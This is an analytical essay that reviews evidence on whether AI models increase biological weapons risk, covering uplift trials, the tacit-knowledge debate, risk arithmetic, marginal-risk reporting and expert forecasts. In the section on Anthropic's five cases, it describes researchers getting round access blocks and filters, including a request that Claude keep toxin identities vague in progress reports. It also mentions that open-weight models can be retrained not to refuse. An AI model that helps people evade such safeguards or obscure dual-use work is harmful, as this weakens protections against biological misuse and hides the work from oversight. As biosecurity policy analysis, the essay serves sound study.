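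People who expect AI to remove this barrier often treat tacit knowledge as tips that nobody has written down yet, a view Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers too narrow. Some personal skills are unconscious, so the people who have them cannot describe them. Other knowledge, which she calls "communal", belongs to a team and tends to disappear when the team breaks up, because no member has all of it. Sandbrink uses the same word for knowledge spread across specialists in different fields, which an LLM might well combine from their publications. An LLM has no such source for what a particular team learned by working together. So two experts could disagree about whether AI can supply "communal" knowledge simply because they mean different things by it.

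She also argues that unskilled users cannot tell whether an AI's advice is right, and that even correct instructions need adjusting to local equipment and materials. The trial by Hong and colleagues supports her first point, since the models often gave novices wrong advice about cloning.

Kathleen Vogel, another scholar of weapons programmes, studied the people who assess the threat. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), she examined cases including the Soviet anthrax work and the mobile weapons laboratories that US officials wrongly believed Iraq had before the 2003 invasion. She found that social factors in laboratories, organisations and politics had shaped American assessments since the 1990s. More recently, she has complained that most attention in biological threat assessment goes to the AI technology itself. Her work is a reason to distrust any estimate based only on what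 a technology can do, but it does not show how large the error is likely to be.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) make the most direct reply in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, where they doubt that tacit knowledge is as important as the historians believe. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who, without formal expertise, carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. From this case and past efforts to document how scientists construct viruses, they drew up a list of "elements of success" that a model can put into words. They then asked three models from 2024 for guidance on recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that such models can already guide a motivated user, and that safety assessments relying on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security.

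Their evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The dialogues tested what the models could explain, and nobody used the explanations in a laboratory. Explosives are also an awkward comparison, because Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the unpredictability of living organisms makes biological weapons work especially hard. And we can't tell from one man's success how many others tried and failed.

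Jasper Götting, who led the work on the Virology Capabilities Test, disagrees for a different reason. He told Transformer that people may call some knowledge "tacit" only because nobody can keep so many scattered details in mind without years of experience. An LLM can, which would explain how it outscores virologists at troubleshooting without having worked in a lab. Harvard's Belfer Center likewise thinks LLMs and open-source biological tools can substitute for knowledge that once took decades to acquire, and regards this as the most immediate misuse risk.

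AI might get round the barrier in two other ways. It could coach a person through the work. Anthropic has argued that an advanced model could respond while an unfamiliar procedure is going wrong, which a website cannot do. AI could also direct machines that do the work. Remote laboratories with AI-directed robots are starting to reduce the need for manual skill, but according to Transformer many tasks still have too many steps to automate fully.

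The Stepnogorsk case partly supports both sides. Written protocols failed there, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says, but the staff made progress once they worked with visiting experts. An AI coach could provide some of that help. How much depends on whether the experts mainly explained things or mainly demonstrated them, and she believes people often pass on important skills without noticing. The Soviet and American programmes also had different aims from the projects that worry Brent and McKelvey. A military programme has to produce, store and deliver a weapon reliably, so its delays may make a smaller, cruder project look harder than it is. They may equally make it look easier, since the programmes had money, staff and buildings that a small group would lack.

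### Materials and motive

Some experts think that knowledge and skill get too much attention. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that turning an organism in a dish into a weapon takes further stages, each of which needs different expertise and can fail in new ways. Contamination sometimes defeated even the US and Soviet programmes. Covert programmes also have to buy equipment wherever they can, and the pieces may not work together. She therefore values export controls for the delay and extra research they cause, even when they do not stop a programme.

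Brent and McKelvey, writing with RAND's president, Jason Matheny, are less confident in physical barriers. They acknowledge that some people cannot get access to the right laboratories, but say technological advances mean such barriers are "falling apart" (quoted in Hiebert, *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*). Uplift trials can't show whether they are right, because the organisers provide the laboratory and the materials.

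Steph Batalis of CSET emphasises motive. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. She told Transformer that having the skills doesn't necessarily make someone want to use a biological weapon. If so, giving the skills to more people might add little danger. Amodei, by contrast, thinks attacks are rare because the people with the motive have mostly lacked the ability, and that AI could give it to them.

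Experts cannot settle the disagreement by looking at past attacks. Batalis counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, too few to tell whether a lack of knowledge stopped other people from carrying one out. Researchers who study cyberattacks, by contrast, have many successes and failures to learn from.

### How far progress on tests carries over

Experts also disagree about what rising test scores imply for laboratory work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that since the 1980s people have expected one technology after another, including DNA synthesis and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, to make biological weapons easy for unskilled people to produce. One of the experts in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews from about 2023, had heard such claims for 20 years and thought AI was in the "hype part of that cycle". Another suspected that biology was too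 messy for machine learning to master as it had mastered chess. A third found the trend alarming and warned that AI systems, which at the time answered some questions about biotechnology well and others terribly, might be highly skilled within a year.

The third expert has proved closer to right about written knowledge, although the change took longer than a year. Models now outscore most human experts on several tests, but those scores do not settle what happens in the laboratory. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologists Katelyn Jetelina and Claire Dillavou expect physical laboratory work to remain necessary for the foreseeable future. Anthropic, by contrast, expects its models' impact on biology to grow as they approach or exceed expert performance.

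Earlier technologies prompted exaggerated predictions, so it is reasonable to ask for laboratory evidence about AI. But that record doesn't justify assuming that predictions about AI are exaggerated too, because no earlier technology could discuss a failed experiment with the person who had just done it. The most useful evidence would come from repeating one laboratory trial with successive generations of models. If newer models scored higher on tests but participants were no more likely to complete the laboratory work, the sceptics' position would be much stronger.

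### Chatbots or design tools

In the 80,000 Hours interviews, one expert called ChatGPT "completely uninteresting" as a biosecurity threat, but had changed priorities because of biological design tools. This expert expected the tools to produce dangerous sequences that existing screening of DNA orders would miss. Someone with this view would learn almost nothing about the main risk from a trial of novices using chatbots.

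Other experts doubt that the tools are so useful to an attacker. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, 2024) argued that only states and other sophisticated users had the expertise to exploit the tools. The researchers also expected uneven progress because biological data are expensive to produce and often proprietary. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein structures, and found the results hard to understand.

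An agent could do much of that interpretation. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Transformer that he expects people to use the tools this way soon. If he is right, asking whether LLMs or design tools matter more will make less sense, and testing either one alone will underestimate what a user can do with both.

### Who has to prove what

Peppin and colleagues made the best-known sceptical case, based on the evidence available in December 2024. They asked whether anyone had a sound account of how AI would increase biological risk and a reliable way to test it. They found four studies of LLMs. The MIT classroom exercise did not compare LLMs with the internet alone, the RAND and OpenAI trials were inconclusive, and Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without giving its sample size or full method. Peppin and colleagues also knew of no case of someone using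 a biological design tool to cause real harm.

Peppin and colleagues concluded that biological harm from AI was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but thought it irresponsible to dismiss the possibility. They wanted researchers to study the whole chain from intention to release, and they wanted policymakers to seek better evidence before mandating tests that lacked a sound theory or method. They opened their conclusion with Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which puts the burden of proof on those who say the danger is real.

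This was a reasonable account of the few studies then available, though studies that small could have missed a real effect. Researchers have since done some of the work recommended in the paper, including larger trials comparing LLMs with the internet and trials in the laboratory. Both sides have found encouragement in the results, but the trials still cover only some of the steps needed to cause biological harm.

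The authors do not appear to have published a joint update, and their more recent work does not show whether they have changed their minds. Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper and Sayash Kapoor contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, which describes the evidence on novices and experts as contested. Casper also co-authored *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), and Anka Reuel was on its expert panel. The panel ranked weapons and cyberattacks among the five most severe AI risks, but its members answered anonymously, and that category covers much more than biology.

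Brent and McKelvey fear that flawed reassurance could make an attack more likely. This is the opposite of the mistake that worried Peppin and colleagues. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks regulation should follow from close observation of what scientists can actually do with AI, rather than be the first response. Anthropic restricted its recent models without waiting for such evidence, because it could no longer rule out that they would help a sophisticated user.

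A better trial would inform all the experts, but they could still disagree about how much proof to require. That depends partly on how bad they think it would be to obstruct useful research needlessly, compared with failing to prevent an epidemic.

### Anthropic's five cases

The cases Anthropic published in September 2026 added a new kind of evidence, because they concern working scientists using AI for their own purposes. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

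In the first case, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could have made it more harmful. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator was back within days.

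In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher used only Anthropic's weakest models because of the filters on stronger ones. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited help, mainly with data analysis and study design. In the third case, Claude Opus 5 helped draft another grant application from start to finish in about an hour. The application was to study how the family of viruses that includes smallpox evades the immune system. The filters did not block the work, which focused on weakening a virus.

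The last two cases involved toxins. One researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for optimising them, and said the aim was to find painkillers and other drugs. The other redesigned several toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports. The filters let most of this through because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential.

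Anthropic itself reads the cases as state-linked researchers evading its controls to do dual-use work (which could serve peaceful or harmful ends), not as a sign of an imminent threat. When it separately checked 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic adds that scientists may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet programme Biopreparat believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

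Some press accounts went further than Anthropic did. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic had not claimed. Portside's article described the venom project as an attempt to make toxins more harmful and left out the project's stated medical purpose. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, was more careful, calling the situation "incredibly nuanced" in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

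Outside experts mostly urged caution about what the cases mean. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody could tell from them whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. There are good reasons to study the pathogens because they cause disease naturally, and the US military also funds research on infectious diseases. The scientists may have hidden their identities because the work was secret, or because they wanted the best tools for their careers. An anonymous specialist in AI and biosecurity agreed that the cases could involve legitimate researchers getting round a geographical block. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, was more concerned that Anthropic had acted voluntarily, since no US policy requires developers to test their models for such risks.

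The cases support those who think trials should include skilled users, because these users clearly want the models and will go to some trouble to get them. The cases are much weaker evidence of uplift. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows what the scientists would have achieved without Claude. A grant application written in an hour mainly shows that Claude saved time on writing. Anthropic could also report only what it detected, so its five cases do not rule out attempts by novices or show what people do with models that run on their own computers.

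### Secrecy, interests and who gets asked

Part of the disagreement comes from evidence that only some people can see. In a system card quoted by Transformer, Anthropic wrote that restrictions on information were one reason for its "limited understanding of the threat actors". Governments know more about weapons programmes, but they cannot see most conversations with AI models. Anthropic can see conversations with its own models, but outsiders have to rely on its summaries. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that the United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, so it has no current practitioners who could say which claims are realistic. Nuclear weapons programmes still employ such people. Without them in biology, experts rely more on what they already believe.

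Financial interests and professional backgrounds can affect the debate in more than one direction. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* has several authors who worked for Cohere or Mistral, AI developers that might have to pay for any tests governments required. Anthropic's warnings may make its models look powerful and its safeguards necessary, although publishing evidence of misuse is also embarrassing. Jetelina wondered whether some of September's alarm about AI was meant to raise a company's value before it sold shares. Biosecurity organisations attract funding partly because people take the threat seriously, while historians of weapons programmes have spent their careers studying why such programmes fail. None of this means anyone is arguing in bad faith, but people tend to study the questions their work has taught them to ask, and they notice weak evidence more readily when it contradicts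 their views.

Some of the evidence is also less independent than it looks. Peppin and colleagues found that the consultancy Gryphon Scientific had been involved in three of the four LLM studies they reviewed, and that papers on AI safety and papers on managing biological risk rarely cited each other.

Reported expert opinion depends on which experts are asked. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 AI specialists, 80,000 Hours chose biosecurity professionals it considered trustworthy, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed people who had worked on biological weapons. AI specialists may know more about how quickly models improve, and people who have worked on weapons may know more about what goes wrong in production, but few people know both subjects well.

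### Which disputes could data settle?

Better experiments could narrow several of these disputes, though each would leave something open.

| Disputed point | Evidence that would help | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Whether novices or trained people matter more | Wet-lab trials of both groups with current models | How many people in each group would attempt an attack |
| Whether AI can replace bench skill | Trials comparing an AI coach with a human coach and with the internet alone | Skills that a team builds over years |
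| Whether test scores predict laboratory success | The same wet-lab trial, repeated with successive models | Whether the trend will continue |
| Whether LLMs or design tools matter more | Safe tests of people using agents that run design tools | What future tools will be able to do |
| Whether materials or motive are the main barrier | Better histories of failed attempts, including classified ones | Very few cases, perhaps unlike future ones |
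| Who bears the burden of proof | Estimates of the cost of each kind of mistake | How to weigh those costs against each other |

The dispute in the last row is mainly about values, although people often argue as if it were about data. Koçak and colleagues found that speakers left about 43 per cent of their value premises unstated, compared with about 9 per cent of their factual ones. An expert who calls the evidence for uplift "weak" may mean that the effect is probably small, or that the evidence is not yet good enough to justify restricting research. Another trial could change the first opinion, but an expert who holds the second would also have to say how much evidence would be enough.

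## How does a gain in skill become an estimate of risk?

Suppose every expert accepted that an AI model doubles a novice's chance of completing a laboratory task. To estimate the added danger, they would still need to know how many people try and how often success leads to disaster.

### Absolute, relative and marginal risk

*Absolute risk* is the probability of a harm over a stated period, such as a 0.01 per cent chance of a deliberate epidemic in a given year. *Relative risk* is the risk with an AI tool divided by the risk without it. *Marginal risk* is the risk one model adds beyond what existing models and other sources allow. "Marginal" here means additional, so a marginal risk can be large.

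A simple model connects uplift to risk:

yearly risk ≈ attempts per year × chance of success × chance that a success becomes a catastrophe

In an invented example, there is one attempt a decade (0.1 a year), 1 per cent of attempts succeed and 10 per cent of successes become catastrophes. The yearly risk is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 0.01 per cent. (Strictly, this is the expected number of catastrophes a year, but when it is this small it almost equals the probability of one.) If AI doubles the chance of success, the yearly risk rises to 0.02 per cent. If the better odds also triple the number of attempts, it rises to 0.06 per cent.

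If AI raised the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 0.01% to 0.06%, someone alarmed by the change could report that the catastrophe had become six times as likely, while someone who wasn't alarmed could report that the risk had risen by 0.05 percentage points. The relative figure doesn't show how unlikely the catastrophe still is, and the absolute figure can make it easy to forget how bad it would be. If the catastrophe killed a million people, the added risk would mean 500 more expected deaths a year.

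Uplift trials measure the relative change in one factor, the chance of success, and usually for only part of the work. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect a safety trial should be designed to detect. In the invented case, a fivefold uplift would raise the yearly risk from 0.01 to 0.05 per cent. If there were ten attempts a year instead of one a decade, the same uplift would raise the yearly risk from about 1 to about 5 per cent.

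### Small gains over several steps

An attempt succeeds only if every necessary step does, so small gains at each step can compound. Suppose there are five steps, and a person has a 50 per cent chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or 3.1 per cent. If AI raises the chance at each step to 60 per cent, the overall chance becomes 0.6⁵, or 7.8 per cent, which is about two and a half times as high.

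The steps are rarely independent, because someone who is skilled and patient enough to complete one is more likely to complete the next. In the extreme case, the same people succeed at all five steps and everyone else fails at all five, so overall success rises only from 50 to 60 per cent. Multiplying the success rates as if the steps were independent would therefore make the starting risk look too low and the relative effect of AI look too large.

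Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives the example of a laboratory procedure with 14 hard steps and a 3 per cent chance of error at each. Multiplying the chances of success at each step gives a 65 per cent chance that the whole procedure works. He points out that the true figure should be higher, since a person who has got ten steps right is probably better than average. Gupta and colleagues partly avoided this problem by asking their graders to estimate the chance that a whole plan would work, as well as the chance for each stage.

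Compounding also has a limit when AI doesn't help with one of the steps. Suppose AI raises the chance of success at each of four steps from 50 to 60 per cent, but the fifth has a 1 per cent chance with or without AI. The chance of overall success roughly doubles, from 0.06 to 0.13 per cent, but it could not exceed 1 per cent even if AI made the other four steps certain to succeed.

The trial by Hong and colleagues shows why multiplying per-task gains is risky. Their pooled estimate was a 1.42-fold gain per task, which would compound to nearly threefold over three independent tasks. Yet the LLM group did no better at completing all three core tasks. Chance could explain much of the difference between the projected gain and the observed result.

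### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

The number of steps needed for a biological release also affects who is most likely to cause one. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) modelled a release as a chain of steps. They assumed that a few actors are very powerful and most have little power, and that an actor's chance of completing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. In their model, any given release is likely to come from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. With fewer steps, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

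A simplified example, again with invented numbers, shows why. Assume that a strong actor completes each step 90 per cent of the time and a weak actor 50 per cent of the time, and that there are 100 weak actors for every strong one. Over ten steps, the strong actor succeeds 35 per cent of the time and each weak actor about 0.1 per cent of the time, so the strong actor is more than three times as likely to succeed as the 100 weak actors combined. Over three steps, the weak actors would produce about 17 times as many successes as the strong one. An AI system that removed whole steps could therefore increase the total danger and change who poses the most.

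Montague (2023) describes Sandberg and Nelson as concluding that weak actors as a class pose most of the danger. Their abstract supports that only when the chain of steps is short. Montague also notes their caveat that one step much harder than the rest could overturn the conclusion. In the three-step example, adding a fourth step that the strong actor completes half the time and a weak actor completes once in a thousand attempts would make the strong actor the greater danger again.

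### How many people could do it?

Using any of these models requires an estimate of how many people have the necessary ability. Olvera reports two experts' estimates for the United States in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, an article on the site Second Thoughts.

Matt Sharkey of RAND started with about 100,000 academic staff and doctoral students in biology. He estimated that 20,000 to 30,000 of them had the technical ability and access to the right equipment, and that a third of those could work out the method from published papers. That left 6,000 to 10,000 people, and he thought including the private sector might multiply the figure by 1.5 to 3.

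Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network started with more people, 400,000 to 700,000, because he included technicians and scientists in industry. He reduced this to 40 to 70 people by assuming that only one in ten had the knowledge for the most difficult stage, one laboratory in ten had the equipment, and one person in a hundred could work unsupervised for the hundreds of days required.

Even without the private sector, Sharkey's estimate is at least 85 times as large as Montague's. According to Olvera, they mainly disagreed about how difficult the hardest stage is and whether anyone would notice unauthorised work at night. Montague's result is also the product of his three fractions, which treats them as independent. People who know how to do the hardest stage probably tend to work in laboratories equipped for it, and allowing for that would raise his count and narrow the gap.

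### How many would try?

Intent is harder to estimate than ability. Olvera counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. She argues that such attacks are rare partly because biological weapons work poorly. An attacker cannot control when or where a virus spreads, and can hardly vaccinate their own side in secret. A bomb or a gun is cheaper and more predictable for almost any purpose. AI also makes other kinds of attack easier to plan, so she doubts that it has yet done much to make attackers prefer biology.

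*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is closer to Amodei's view that people have lacked the means more than the motive. If the post is right, making the work easier would increase both the number of attempts and their success rate, as in the invented example where the risk rose sixfold. Olvera's view implies that there would not be many more attempts.

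Records of past plots don't settle the question, because they are incomplete. Righetti notes that public sources list about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told him that more than ten people a year actually intended to use it. Intent also changes over time. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s, so even a complete record might be a poor guide to the next decade.

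The absence of any epidemic caused by terrorists is also weak evidence about the level of risk. If the yearly risk were 0.15 per cent, the chance of 50 years without such an epidemic would be 93 per cent. If the risk were seven times as high, the chance would still be 59 per cent.

### From a test result to a yearly risk

Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, has made one of the few detailed attempts to turn a capability test into a risk estimate. He considers only individuals or groups of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, who try to cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. His model multiplies six factors: the number of people with the necessary education and money, their chance of success in a laboratory, their chance of overcoming practical obstacles such as DNA screening and the police, the share who would try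 in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

He then asks what would happen if a trial found that AI let an extra 10 per cent of people with science and engineering degrees make a known virus in a laboratory, and if AI also helped them write satisfactory plans for the rest of the attack. The table gives his central estimates for the factors that differ between groups, with arrows where he expects AI to change them.

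| | Laboratory biologists with doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number worldwide | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles | About 67% | About 30% | About 30% |
| Would try, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

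Righetti runs simulations over a range of values for each factor, so his totals differ somewhat from those obtained by multiplying the figures in the table. He estimates that about 89,000 people could make a virus and overcome the practical obstacles before the change, and 981,000 after it. In his estimates, the yearly risk of an epidemic rises from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He assumes that nobody adds new safeguards.

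The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti thinks are less likely to try. Under his central values, biologists with doctorates account for about 70 per cent of the successful attempts he expects without the new AI, while science and engineering graduates account for about 60 per cent with it. Experts who worry about novices and those who worry about trained scientists may therefore be thinking about different stages of AI progress.

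Part of the sevenfold increase comes from an assumption that no uplift trial has tested. Righetti doubles the share of graduates and other people who would try, reasoning that more people might do so if they knew AI made success more likely. Without that assumption, his central values give a four- to fivefold increase. He also finds that changing one factor alone has a limited effect. If 10 per cent of graduates could succeed in the laboratory but nothing else changed, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year, but they would exceed 100,000 if one graduate in a million also tried each year.

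His work on persistence suggests that AI would have to help a great deal to raise the overall success rate substantially, because people would need to succeed before most of them gave up. Of the people who put in at least one month of effort, he estimates that 32 per cent would continue for three months, 16 per cent for six and 8 per cent for a year. Without better AI, about 85 per cent of the graduates he expects to succeed would have worked for at least six months.

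The trial by Hong and colleagues didn't find a gain of 10 percentage points, but it doesn't clearly rule one out. At the top of its confidence interval, LLMs would raise completion of the core tasks from 6.6 to about 17 per cent. Those tasks were also easier than the complete procedure Righetti has in mind, and participants had eight weeks rather than three months.

His estimates of the yearly risk span very wide ranges, from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent without the new AI and from 0.15 to about 13 per cent with it. The ratio between the two risks is probably less uncertain than either figure, because much of the uncertainty affects both. If intent is ten times rarer than he thinks, for example, both risks fall tenfold and AI still multiplies the risk by about seven. His estimate of a 20 per cent chance that a release becomes an epidemic relies heavily on private conversations with experts, which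 readers cannot check. A small panel of experts and forecasters who reviewed the model reached broadly similar figures, but had seen his estimates first.

The model also shows how a design tool might greatly increase expected deaths while adding few attacks. In a second scenario, AI also helps people find more dangerous viruses. The yearly risk rises only a little further, from about 1 to 1.3 per cent, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year because the epidemics are worse.

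Righetti leaves out states and larger groups, so he suggests treating his estimates as a lower bound on the total risk from AI misuse in biology. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who works on biosecurity at a British think tank, believe the whole field has focused too much on lone attackers. In a passage that Mauroni quotes in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, they warn that this leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

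### What does one more model add?

A developer deciding whether to release a model may need to know only how much the release would add to the existing risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed a framework for assessing this marginal risk for open-weight models. An analyst first specifies the threat, then describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The analyst then gathers evidence of what open models add compared with closed models and older technology such as search engines, considers how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. When they applied the framework to seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, they found that existing studies rarely measured marginal risk rigorously.

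Reflection's judgement that Beam adds nothing material is based on the same idea. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares Beam with 12 other open-weight models, including Kimi K3. Beam scored slightly higher than Kimi K3 on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test (52 against 50.5 per cent) and on a test about human pathogens (61 against 60 per cent), but well below Kimi K3 on two tests of general biology. Beam also refused about 65 per cent of high-risk biological requests, more than all but one of the other models, although people who download an open-weight model can try to train it not to refuse.

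In Reflection's small trial of written plans, ten novices used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but most of that difference came from one person with Kimi K3 who scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average would have been about 1. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3.

The test scores are reasonable evidence that Beam has about as much relevant biological knowledge as models anyone could already download. The trial adds little to that evidence. It can't support Reflection's conclusion that neither model gives novices material uplift, because no participants worked without AI. Participants' low scores in the trial show that most of them wrote poor plans with either model, but not whether they would have done worse with only a search engine.

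### Ten small increases

The main objection to judging models by marginal risk is that small increases add up. Suppose ten models are released in turn, and each raises the risk by 10 per cent over the previous level. Every developer could call its own contribution small, but the total risk would be about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) as high as at the start. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* raises this concern and finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with the technology available before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available.

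The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if each model adds something. If Beam gives an attacker nothing that Kimi K3 does not, releasing it does not change the risk, and neither would ten such releases. A 10 per cent increase is hard to distinguish from no increase at all. A standard calculation, starting from the 6.6 per cent completion rate in the trial by Hong and colleagues, shows that a trial would need more than 20,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent relative improvement. No developer could run a trial that large before each release, so a series of small increases could go undetected.

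The baseline has already moved in this way. When OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, it concluded that the model was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing ones. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticised this standard as a moving target, set without outside oversight. By November 2026, gpt-oss was one of the 12 models in Reflection's comparison. A model that one developer judged acceptable had become part of the next developer's baseline, though this doesn't show that either release raised the risk.

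Some critics reject marginal-risk reasoning altogether. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a laboratory so careless that it has a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic. The post is right that this would be unacceptable even if another laboratory were just as careless, but the example doesn't count against marginal risk. Each laboratory could have its own accident, so the second adds almost a full percentage point to the monthly risk and would also be unacceptable under a marginal analysis. Two equally capable AI models are different because an attacker who has one may gain nothing from the other. The post's moral point is stronger there, because each developer can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, although withdrawing both would make a difference.

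Even models with the same abilities may not be perfect substitutes. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* argues that matching a competitor's weaker safeguards keeps the total risk constant only under certain conditions. It also warns that one company weakening its safeguards could lead many others to do so at once. The Frontier Model Forum calls gradual increases in risk "risk creep", but notes that a developer held to a fixed historical standard could fall behind less careful competitors without making anyone safer.

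Developers could report comparisons with both baselines. Comparing a new model with the best one already available estimates what its release would change, while comparing it with a fixed point before modern AI estimates the total increase since then. Reflection could have started on the second comparison for Beam by adding a group of participants who had only a search engine.

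## What do expert forecasts say, and how far can they be trusted?

Righetti built his estimate from six factors, several of which rest largely on judgement. Researchers can also ask many well-informed people to estimate the final probability directly. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has done this twice for AI and biology. Both times it asked specialists and *superforecasters*, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions.

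### A yearly risk of 0.3 per cent, or 1.5

The institute recruited 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for its 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The experts included academics from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers from biosecurity think tanks. Most had doctorates, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The institute asked everyone for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. It then asked how their answers would change in each of 13 scenarios in which LLMs had reached a particular ability by early 2026.

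The median expert forecast was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent when experts assumed that an LLM had matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Several other assumed abilities raised the median by about as much. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

The higher figure is five times the lower one, but only 1.2 percentage points above it. If the yearly risk p stays the same, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which is about 3 per cent at the lower risk and 14 per cent at the higher. Since each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, the increase also means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

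The experts thought two safeguards could together remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI. One was a set of measures to keep the most advanced models closed and hard to *jailbreak* (trick into ignoring their restrictions). The other was a legal duty on DNA synthesis companies to screen customers and orders. In a scenario where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25 per cent without these safeguards and 0.4 per cent with both. These figures don't show how much screening would achieve alone. The measures on models are also harder to arrange now than when the experts answered, because anyone can already download capable models such as Kimi K3.

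Most participants expected LLMs to reach the abilities in the scenarios between 2030 and 2040. Within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the best team of virologists. An expert who thought such a score unlikely before 2030 would take its arrival by 2026 as a sign that AI in general was advancing quickly, and would raise the risk estimate partly for that reason. The forecast therefore does not quite support the conclusion that o3's result raised the risk to 1.5 per cent.

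Some evidence also suggests that people did not keep to the 1.5 per cent estimate. When the institute put a very similar question to another panel, months after o3 had passed the test, the median was again 0.3 per cent. The second panel may have been less worried to begin with, or people may have decided, once a model had passed the test, that passing mattered less than they had thought.

### Predicting the laboratory trial

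The second panel also forecast the outcome of the trial by Hong and colleagues before the results were in. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to estimate what share of the novices in each group would complete all three core laboratory tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
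|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters overestimated how well the novices would do, with or without LLMs. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual results, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it was to learn. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

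Although the virologists were worst at predicting how many novices would succeed, they were apparently better than the superforecasters at predicting how much LLMs would help. Dividing each group's median forecast for success with LLMs by its median forecast for success without them gives a predicted uplift of about 1.3 for the virologists, 2 for the superforecasters and 2.3 for the whole panel, against 0.79 in the trial. These ratios are rough, because the ratio of two medians can differ from the ratio a typical forecaster had in mind.

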